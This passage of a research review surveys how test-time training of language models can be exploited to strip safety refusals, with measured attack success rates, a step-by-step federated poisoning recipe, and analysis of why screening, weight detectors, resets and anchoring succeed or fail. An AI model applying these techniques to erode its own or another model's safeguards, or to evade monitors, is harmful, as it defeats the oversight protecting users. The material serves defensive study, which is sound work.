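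Their method has another weakness that an attacker could exploit. It adds a Fisher penalty like EATA's, but uses an average of the weights' own past values as the anchor. If poisoned weights enter that average, the anchor moves, and G/(λF) limits only the weights' distance from the moving anchor.

An attacker who only provokes resets does limited harm. A model that resets at every step still recomputes its normalization statistics, so it loses only the accuracy it gained from updating its weights. On the medium level of Press and colleagues' streams, accuracy would fall from RDumb's 38.9% to the 27.9% of a model that adapts only its statistics, still well above the frozen network's 17.3%. Lim and colleagues found that some unnecessary resets improved accuracy. A trigger that fires too easily is therefore less dangerous than one an attacker can keep from firing, and adding resets on a fixed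 schedule would limit the damage when an attacker suppresses the trigger.

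## What has been measured on language models that update on their inputs

Most language models keep their weights fixed in use, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed several ways to keep training them on the text they receive. These models normalize the values for each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so an attacker has no shared batch statistics to shift and has to influence the weights instead.

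The harm researchers have measured is also different. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and three 2026 studies tested whether updates undo this training. In two, the attacker is the user who receives the harmful answer, and nobody else's session changes. In the third, the model trains on a mixture of prompts, so harmful prompts can also affect its answers to ordinary ones.

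### Lowering perplexity on the incoming text

Entropy minimization transfers poorly to language models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, measured how closely a model's answers matched reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On geography questions, TENT cut the score of Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from 0.245 to 0.078. Their own method, TLM, minimizes perplexity instead, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text x of T tokens, it is

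$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1};\theta)\Big).$$

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20.

TLM lowers the perplexity of the user's question, since nobody has supplied the answer. This can still help with the answer y, because one small step with learning rate η changes the answer's log-probability by about

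$$\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\big]^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\theta).$$

The product is positive if the weight changes that make the question more likely also make the answer more likely. Hu and colleagues checked 400 batches of questions and answers and found that it was zero or positive in 98.75% of them.

TLM also weights each text:

$$S(x) = \lambda\,\frac{\mathcal{P}(x)}{\mathcal{P}_0} \ \text{ if } \mathcal{P}(x) > \mathcal{P}_0, \quad\text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

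with λ = 0.1 and a threshold $\mathcal{P}_0$ of about 20. EATA skips inputs that the model is unsure about, while TLM skips the ones it already predicts well. A text with a perplexity of 100 gets about five times the weight of one just above the threshold.

The updates change only a low-rank adapter, which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Hu and colleagues found that models forgot less of their earlier knowledge with adapters than when all the weights could change.

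TLM raised scores by 16 to 98% over the unadapted models across four models and four specialist subjects. When Llama-3-8B answered questions while still adapting, its scores rose by 5 to 6% in medicine and finance, 14% in geography and 89% in agriculture.

### Gradient steps as memory, and rewards from votes

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses updates to store a long text in the weights of a model that can attend directly to only about 8,000 tokens. While processing the text, the model takes a gradient step about every thousand tokens to improve its predictions of the text. The steps change one type of layer in the last quarter of the network, and a fixed layer beside each one protects earlier knowledge. With 3 billion parameters, the model matched the performance of a standard one that attends to the whole text, and ran 2.7 times as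 fast at 128,000 tokens. None of the three safety studies tested this design.

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, proposed for problems with a definite answer, trains the model on its own majority votes:

1. Generate 64 solutions to the same problem.
2. Treat the most common final answer, y*, as correct.
3. Give a reward r of 1 to each solution that ends in y* and 0 to the others.
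4. Change the weights to raise the expected reward:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(y,y^*)\big]$$

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) raised a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's score on a 2024 competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. Like pseudo-labeling, it reinforces any mistake that most of the model's solutions share. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that there is no formal account of when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

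Some companies already retrain their models on user behavior every few hours. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on signals from live user interactions and describes releasing a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates that account to March 2026. For Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types, Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. This differs from test-time training because the weights stay fixed between releases and the company first turns user behavior into rewards. But all users receive each new version, so malicious users could in principle affect the model for everyone.

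### Updates that last for one answer

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested updates that the service discards after each request. They used 50 harmful requests and seven models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. For each request, each model took up to ten gradient steps and generated ten answers, which another language model judged. The best-of-ten success rate is the share of requests for which at least one answer was harmful.

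They compared three settings in which a service might offer test-time training. The model trained on the request itself, on five example exchanges from the user, or on the opening of an answer that the user supplied. In the last two settings, the attacker's text showed a model starting to comply with harmful requests. These are the best-of-ten success rates with low-rank adapters:

| Training text | Average, no update | Average, five steps | Average, worst number of steps for each model | Llama-3-70B, five steps | Qwen3-32B, five steps |
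|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request itself | 4.0% | 7.4% | 17.1% | 4% | 2% |
| Five example exchanges | 4.0% | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94% | 78% |
| Opening of an answer | 4.0% | 89.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 96% |

Antonelli and colleagues emphasize that training on the request alone raised the average from 4% to 17%. The 17% uses the number of steps that did the most harm to each model. When all seven models take the same number of steps, the average is 12.9% after one step and 5.7% after ten. The two largest models hardly changed. Lowering perplexity on a single request therefore seems to weaken refusals in some small models, by an amount that depends heavily on the settings.

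The other two settings did far more damage, but they require a service that lets users supply training examples or part of an answer. The weight updates caused most of the damage. In a control that put the same five examples into the conversation and left the weights unchanged, the average success rate was only 10.9%. The models also seem to have become more compliant in general. Examples from one category of harm produced success rates above 85% in almost every other category, and Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests fell from 12.8% to 0.1%.

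Training this hard on a few words can also break a model, making it repeat an agreeable opening or write gibberish. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such outputs, and the judge marked all of them as harmful. They therefore counted an answer as a success only if it passed a separate check for real content.

They knew of no commercial service that offered test-time training, so they repeated the attacks through one that lets customers train adapters. After ten steps, attacks on GPT-OSS-120B, a model with about 120 billion parameters, succeeded 100% of the time with example exchanges, 98% with the opening of an answer and 0% with the request alone.

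### Updates that last for a conversation

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat service that keeps its updates until the conversation ends. The service answers each message with the current adapter, then takes one gradient step on that message under TLM's rule and uses the updated adapter for the next one. It never trains on its own answers. The attacker is an ordinary user who can choose the messages but can't see the weights or supply example answers.

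The researchers prepared 100 conversations of 12 messages, each leading to a different harmful request in the last message. The service updated the model after each of the first 11 messages. Because a long conversation can weaken a model's refusals even when its weights are fixed, the researchers ran each conversation twice with identical user messages, once with updates and once without. A judge model scored the final answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counted as a success.

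| Model | Single answer, no updates | Single answer, updates | Best of ten, no updates | Best of ten, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updates raised the success rate by 13.0 points for a single answer and by 22.25 points for the best of ten. The best-of-ten rate rose most for the two models that had resisted best without updates, more than doubling for both.

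TLM's formula may explain why learning from a question can make a harmful answer more likely. A step that makes the question more probable also makes closely related answers more probable, and the formula does not distinguish useful answers from harmful ones.

### Which text causes the rise

Simply changing the weights might weaken refusals, whatever the text. To test this, Feng and colleagues kept the attacker's messages in the conversation but trained the adapter on something else. Averaged over the four models, the success rates were:

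| Text the adapter learned from | Single answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.25% | 43.75% |
| The attacker's messages | 47.25% | 66.00% |
| Benign text on the same topic | 33.75% | 43.50% |
| Harmful text on another topic | 34.50% | 48.25% |
| Benign text on another topic | 31.75% | 43.50% |

The rise almost disappeared with any of the three replacements, so neither the topic nor harmful content was enough to cause it alone. Results for individual models varied more. For example, benign text on the same topic raised Llama-3.1-8B's best-of-ten rate from 20% to 30%, though with 100 conversations per model, a gap that size could be chance.

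The tests also included two older kinds of attack conversation that avoid openly harmful content before the last message. With one of them, updates changed the best-of-ten rate by between −16 and +4 points, depending on the model. With the other, no result changed by more than 2.5 points. This fits the idea that the adapter has to learn from openly harmful text, but these conversations had only five messages, so there were four updates instead of 11, which could explain part of the difference.

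In another control, Feng and colleagues shuffled the first 11 messages. Success rates fell both with and without updates, but updates still added 16 to 26 points to the best-of-ten rate, so the increase doesn't depend on one particular message order.

### The adapter and the conversation

Updates can affect the last answer in two ways. They change the weights that produce it, and they also change the model's earlier answers, which stay in the conversation. Feng and colleagues separated the two on Qwen3-8B by combining each conversation with each version of the adapter. The table gives the success rate for a single answer and then for the best of ten:

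| Earlier conversation | Original adapter | Adapter after 11 updates |
|---|---|---|
| From the session without updates | 59% / 67% | 66% / 71% |
| From the session with updates | 60% / 80% | 73% / 85% |
| None | 1% / 5% | 8% / 35% |

In the last row, the model receives only the harmful request, so any difference comes from the weights. The updates raised the best-of-ten rate there from 5% to 35%. Within a conversation, the earlier answers also mattered. With the original adapter, the best-of-ten rate was 80% when those answers came from the session with updates and 67% when they did not. Deleting the adapter just before the last message would therefore have left much of the increase in place.

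The changed weights mostly affected the request the conversation had been leading to. Without any earlier conversation, a single answer succeeded 8% of the time on that request but only 2.1% on the last requests of the other 99 conversations, compared with 1% for the original adapter. This effect is much narrower than the one Antonelli and colleagues found in models trained on the beginnings of compliant answers. This may be because learning how to start complying transfers to any request, while learning the wording of one user's questions mostly helps with those questions.

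Feng and colleagues tested only models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, with one update rule and at most 11 updates, and they turned off step-by-step reasoning in the two models that offer it. Their service also gave each conversation a new adapter, so no user could affect another. The 2.1% suggests little spillover if users shared an adapter after one such conversation, but the effect of hundreds of such conversations is unknown. They also evaluated two safeguards, one that screens incoming messages and one that checks the adapter for unsafe changes.

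### Training on a mixture of prompts

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) come closest to studying how one person's inputs affect another's answers. They used TTRL to train five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests, which made up 37.5% of the mixture. They then measured how often the models complied with other harmful requests from the same collection and how many of the mathematics problems they solved.

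Training on mathematics alone changed compliance little, with one exception. Adding harmful requests lowered compliance in 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three collections of harmful requests, and raised it in only one. This is because TTRL rewards the most common answer, so a model that usually refuses a request learns to refuse it more consistently. In this setup, the last token of each answer served as its vote. Refusals tend to end in the same words, so their votes agree, while compliant answers end in many different ways. The one increase, from 82% to 94%, came from a model that already complied with most of the requests.

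Ordinary instructions had the opposite effect. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless prompts from a public collection instead, all five models complied with more harmful requests. In the table, compliance refers to the first of the three collections:

| Model | Compliance before | After adding harmful requests | After adding ordinary instructions | Problems solved before | After mathematics only | After adding harmful requests | After adding ordinary instructions |
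|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 5% | 38% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 10% | 25% | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 2% | 22% | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3B | 5% | 1% | 20% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 1% | 3% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

(For Llama-8B after mathematics only, another table in the paper gives 11.0%.)

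These results seem to contradict those of Feng and colleagues, who found that harmful messages weakened refusals and that benign text made little difference. However, TLM trains on the user's words whatever the model answers, whereas TTRL reinforces the model's own answers. Under TTRL, refusing a harmful request therefore reinforces refusal, and following an ordinary instruction reinforces compliance. Khattar and colleagues also trained for up to 350 steps, compared with 11 in the chat experiments.

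The mathematics results show how harmful requests can affect other users. Every addition of harmful requests reduced what the models gained from training. In eight of the 15 combinations, all with Llama models, the model solved fewer problems than before training, so keeping the weights fixed would have been better. The training logs suggest a collapse like the one in image classifiers, with models giving the same stock phrases and answers to different problems. The runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model's behavior, so they don't show how much anchoring would have helped.

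An attacker can also use the reward to weaken a model's refusals. Khattar and colleagues combined a harmful request and a mathematics problem in each prompt, so that rewarding the mathematics also rewarded compliance with the request. Llama-8B's compliance with separate harmful requests rose from about 1% to 45%, and it solved only 3.3% of the mathematics problems. But these prompts made up all of the training data, which an attacker on a shared service could rarely arrange. The result also depended on which harmful requests the prompts contained. With a different set, the same model's compliance rose for the first 100 steps and then returned to its original level.

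## Which defenses carry over to language models

Several defenses for image classifiers depend on features that language models lack, such as normalization statistics shared across a batch. The table lists each defense's nearest counterpart for language models and whether researchers have tested it on language models that update on their inputs.

| Defense for image models | Nearest counterpart for language models | Tests with test-time updates |
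|---|---|---|
| Median or blended batch statistics | Median or trimmed mean over many users' updates | None known, only in federated training |
| Entropy or confidence filter | Perplexity threshold, content screening, reward filter | Yes |
| Trigger that watches for collapse | Detector that compares the weights before and after updates | Yes |
| Averaged teacher, augmented copies | Slow average of the adapter, paraphrased messages | None known |
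| Penalty on weight changes | The same penalty, or safety examples mixed into the updates | None known, only in ordinary fine-tuning |
| Full reset | Discarding the adapter after each answer or conversation | Yes, as part of the services that researchers attacked |

### From batch statistics to users' updates

Median batch normalization has no direct use in a language model that normalizes each token separately. Taking a median over one token's values would change the network's calculations without protecting one user from another.

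Averages over users return, however, if a service combines their updates. Suppose it computes one update from each of k users' text and adds the average to a shared adapter. A single extreme update can then move the average by any amount, as a single malicious image can move a batch mean. The service could instead take a median for each number in the adapter. Writing $u_{ij}$ for user i's update to number j, the rule that *XFED* (2026) gives for federated learning becomes

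$$\Delta_j = \operatorname{med}(u_{1j},u_{2j},\dots,u_{kj}).$$

A trimmed mean discards outlying values before averaging. One version drops the m largest and m smallest values, where m is the expected number of malicious updates, and another keeps only the k − 2m values nearest the median. Krum instead uses the single update closest to its nearest neighbors. As in MedBN, the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as malicious updates are a minority.

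An update within that range can still do harm. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, attacked systems in which many computers (workers) train one model together. Their attack hides malicious updates within the normal spread of the honest ones:

1. From the attacker's own workers, estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter. The attacker does not need to see anyone else's updates.
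2. Find the largest z for which enough honest values probably lie beyond $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ to make that point the median.
3. Submit $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$ for every parameter from every malicious worker.

In their example, 24 of 50 workers are malicious, so the attacker needs only two honest values further out to form a majority, which gives z = 1.75. A smaller malicious share lowers this limit. With 20%, the median can move by only about 0.32 standard deviations, the same limit as for MedBN. But the attacker can push every parameter in a consistent direction over many rounds.

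Baruch and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With 20% of the workers malicious and z = 1, accuracy fell by 45% of its original value under a trimmed mean and 66% under Krum, but only 28% under plain averaging. Trimming made things worse because it keeps the malicious values, which are close to the median, and discards honest values on the other side. By a rough calculation, the attack moves the trimmed mean by about 0.5 standard deviations and the plain average by 0.2.

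They also trained the network to give a chosen label to any image with a bright square in one corner. With 24% of the workers malicious, the attack worked on 80.7% of these images under a trimmed mean and 7.3% under plain averaging. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because one worker can control the average by sending extreme values.

Attackers have since refined the idea by optimizing malicious updates against particular aggregation rules, as *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that each rule also depends on an assumption. Medians and trimmed means look for abnormal values in single parameters, while distance-based rules such as Krum assume that honest updates cluster. An attacker can craft updates that look normal by either standard. *XFED*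 describes PoisonedFL, an attack that keeps its malicious updates consistent from round to round and requires only the models that the server broadcasts.

Two groups have tested these rules on language models. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, had ten clients train adapters for Llama2-7B on questions and answers, with three of the clients using harmful answers. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, ran a similar test on Llama3.1-8B. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the final model answered safely, according to a judge model:

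| Aggregation rule | Llama2-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Average | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Median | 23.9% | not reported |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Krum (Llama3.1-8B: a version that averages several updates) | 27.9% | 20.6% |

The robust rules hardly helped. Ye and colleagues explain that harmful answers and ordinary helpful ones both teach a model to answer directly and in detail, so they produce similar updates. When they compared the clients' updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group.

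Both groups used a setup that puts the median at a disadvantage. Only three of the ten clients, chosen at random, took part in each round. With three malicious clients in the pool, malicious clients form a majority of the participants in 22 of the 120 possible draws, or 18%, and the median's guarantee no longer holds in those rounds. A service that combined hundreds of users' updates at a time would rarely face a malicious majority if the same share of its users were malicious.

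Tao and colleagues did tell the updates apart, by training a simple linear classifier on labeled examples of benign and malicious adapter updates from the network's first layer. They then gave less weight to clients that the classifier flagged as suspicious. In the same test, the share of safe answers rose to between 66% and 77%, depending on the version. However, the malicious clients used harmful data from the same sources as the classifier's training examples and did not try to evade it. The classifier also requires every client to start its adapter from the same random values, and it may need retraining for each new model.

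Applying any of this to test-time training is an inference. If the service computes the updates itself, the attacker controls only the text and can't set each parameter to a chosen value as Baruch and colleagues did, which should make the attack harder. But users write about very different things, so their honest updates probably vary widely, which makes a malicious update harder to detect. Robust aggregation doesn't help when each conversation has its own adapter, as in the chat service that Feng and colleagues studied, because one user supplies all the updates and there are no honest ones to outweigh the attacker's.

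### Filtering what the model learns from

TLM, the update rule in that chat service, already filters its input, but it favors text the model predicts poorly, the opposite of an entropy filter. At the recommended perplexity threshold of about 20, the filter skipped at most 2.0% of the attack messages on any of the four models. Turning the threshold on or off changed the attack's success rates by at most 4 percentage points.

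Raising the threshold from 1 to 20 also divides the weight of every remaining message by 20, but this probably mattered little. The service used AdamW, an optimizer that divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor barely changes the steps.

A service could reverse the rule and skip surprising text, but attackers can write fluent, predictable requests. The service would also lose the specialist text that TLM is meant to learn from.

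A more direct defense is to screen the content of messages. Feng and colleagues applied Qwen3Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe text, to each of the first 11 messages separately and ended the session at the first one it labeled unsafe. This stopped all 100 attack conversations before the final request, at message 6.6 on average.

This is the best result for any of the safeguards they tried, but the test was easy. The attack's instructions called for openly harmful messages toward the end of each conversation, and nobody had designed the conversations to get past a screen. Feng and colleagues also don't report how often the screen stops benign users, which matters because a long conversation gives it many chances to err. If it wrongly flagged 1% of benign messages, independently of one another, it would end about 10% of benign conversations within 11 messages.

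An attacker might pass the screen by avoiding explicit harm, but updates did not consistently help the two older attacks that did this. An attacker might therefore be unable to both pass the screen and teach the adapter something useful, although the researchers did not run the screen on those shorter conversations. Even without updates, one of the two attacks succeeded on 42 to 64% of the requests in ten tries, so a service would still need its ordinary protections.

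Ending the session may be stricter than necessary, because the added risk came mostly from training on the attack messages. A service could instead answer a flagged message without training on it, and discard the adapter in case earlier messages had already changed it. False alarms would also be less disruptive, because a benign user would lose some adaptation but keep the conversation. Feng and colleagues did not test this alternative.

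In test-time reinforcement learning, a defender can also filter the reward. Khattar and colleagues gave no reward when the majority answer was not a number, since the mathematics problems all had numerical answers. When they mixed ordinary harmful requests into the training of Qwen-0.5B, the model learned nothing from those requests, and its progress in mathematics did not suffer. The filter failed on the two Qwen models when each prompt combined a harmful request with a mathematics problem, because the answer then ended in a number and the model was rewarded for complying with both parts. A confidence filter on an image model has the same weakness, because an attacker can craft inputs that have the property it tests for.

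### Monitoring the weights

A service can also look for signs of harm in the updated model itself. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector that keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions $q_i$, each with a reference answer $t_i$ that complies. It measures how much an update lowers the perplexity P of each reference answer and divides the average by the standard deviation across the set:

$$D_i = P_{\theta}(t_i \mid q_i) - P_{\theta'}(t_i \mid q_i), \qquad d = \frac{\bar D}{s_D}$$

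Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the update. If d exceeds a threshold chosen for that model, the service flags the update.

Antonelli and colleagues tested the detector in the setting it was designed for, giving four models five gradient steps on either harmful example exchanges or benign instructions and mathematics problems. On requests they had not used to choose the thresholds, the detector caught all the harmful updates and flagged at most 2% of the benign ones. They did not test an adaptive attack, but they expect that an attacker who learned or guessed the private questions could probably evade the detector.

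Feng and colleagues then applied it to their chat service, which ran Qwen3-8B with TLM's recommended threshold. The detector compared the adapter at the start of each conversation with the one before the last message. It flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which succeeded. With a new threshold chosen on half of the sessions, the detector still missed all 50 attacks in the other half.

The formula explains much of this failure. Suppose an update lowers the perplexity by the same amount a on a share p of the reference answers and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

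$$d \approx \frac{pa}{a\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} .$$

The amount a cancels out, so if the update affects only one reference answer in 100, d is about 0.1 however large the change. The update would have to affect about 37 of the 100 answers to reach the published threshold of 0.77 for this model. The detector's original test used attacks that weaken refusals in general and so shift many reference answers together, while the chat attack mostly affects one request.

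Feng and colleagues also compared the weights before and after each update, using the highest of the 11 scores in each session. At the published threshold, this flagged 80% of the attack sessions but also 81% of 400 sessions built from real users' messages. They point out that taking the highest score gives a benign session 11 opportunities to cross the threshold. If each benign update had a 14% chance of crossing it, about 81% of sessions would do so at least once. The formula may also contribute to the false alarms, because a very small update can score highly if it shifts all the references by a similar amount.

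Raising the detector's threshold eliminated detections along with false alarms. With false alarms limited to 2%, the detector flagged none of the 50 held-out attack sessions and none of the 200 held-out benign ones. With a 10% limit, it flagged 6 of each.

A detector with references matched to each conversation might detect a narrower change. For example, it could measure whether the updates had made the model more willing to answer harmful requests on the topic under discussion. The service would have to generate such requests for every conversation, and no one has published a test of whether this would work.

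### Discarding, averaging and anchoring the weights

Discarding the updated weights after each answer or conversation prevents one user's updates from reaching another user. But the attacks by Antonelli and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues did harm before the reset, as instant attacks on image models do.

A reset mid-conversation would also leave the model's earlier answers in place, and these accounted for part of the rise in the chat experiments. To undo the updates fully, a service would have to remove those answers or regenerate them with the original weights.

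If a service kept one adapter for all its users, fixed resets should limit how long poisoned weights last, as they do in image models. But resetting every 1,000 steps would be far too slow to stop the chat attack, which needed only 11 steps. Those steps were also small. With AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00005, each number in the adapter moves roughly that much per step, or about 0.0006 in total, although the layer then multiplies the adapter's output by 64.

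A slow average would not suit such short sessions either. With the 0.999 smoothing factor from the image tests, the averaged adapter would absorb only about 1% of the change after 11 updates, so the user would see little harm but almost no benefit. On a shared adapter, averaging would only delay a sustained attack. Paraphrasing messages before training on them would be the counterpart of augmentation. This might disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording, but a harmful request keeps its meaning when paraphrased. These are inferences from the image results, and there are no published measurements for language models.

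Weight penalties are easy to apply to an adapter that starts with no effect, because they only need to pull it back toward zero. As argued for image models, the penalty would limit how far malicious inputs could move the adapter by pushing it steadily in one direction. But no published work appears to have tested whether a weight penalty, or mixing safety examples into the updates, protects a language model during test-time training.

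The closest evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. For each task they mixed 500 safety examples into 5,000 task examples. Of the 500, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and the rest paired a harmless request that looked suspicious with a helpful answer. The loss was

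$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{answers}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{match}} .$$

The second term trains the model on the supplied answers. The third is a form of anchoring, but it acts on outputs instead of weights. It penalizes the squared difference between the model's raw token scores on the safety examples and those of the original model. These are the averages over three task orders, with wrong refusals measured on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

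| Training | Mistral-7B, harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B, harmless requests refused | Llama-3-8B, harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Tasks and supplied answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Tasks and matching | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
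| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Matching the original outputs kept the models close to their original behavior, so they were only about as safe as the original models. Supplied answers made them much safer but much less helpful. Mistral-7B's refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Scores on the three tasks stayed about the same under all the methods, so an operator who monitored only those scores would miss the extra refusals.

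The study also shows that a model can stay close to the original and still be unsafe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Mistral-7B, training on tasks alone and training with supplied answers turned this direction by similar amounts, with cosine similarities to the original of 0.74 and 0.72. Yet the model trained on tasks alone answered 69.6% of the harmful requests, while the one trained with supplied answers answered 1.0%. A detector that only measured how far the direction had turned could not have distinguished the two models.

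These models were not under attack, and they trained on thousands of examples instead of 11 messages. At the same mixing rate, an 11-update conversation would include about one safety example, so a service would probably need a much higher rate. An attack aimed at a single request could also succeed despite safety examples that don't resemble it, for the same reason that it evades the perplexity detector. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) comes a little closer to an attack because it fine-tunes on data that is 10% unsafe, while penalizing changes in the model's predictions for safety-related tokens. However, it does not address test-time updates either.

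A service with shared weights could also repair them after training. In the federated test, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Llama2-7B for 500 steps on 1,000 examples that another language model had generated, some with safe refusals and some with ordinary helpful answers. The share of safe answers rose from 26.0% to 84.2%, higher than without the attack, and the model's score on a general test of helpfulness hardly changed. When the poisoned model generated the examples itself, the share rose to 72.9%, but the helpfulness score fell from 4.14 to 3.73 out of 10. A company that retrains on its users' behavior and releases a new version every few hours could run the repair before each release. The repair would be too slow for a model that has to answer the next message immediately after an update.
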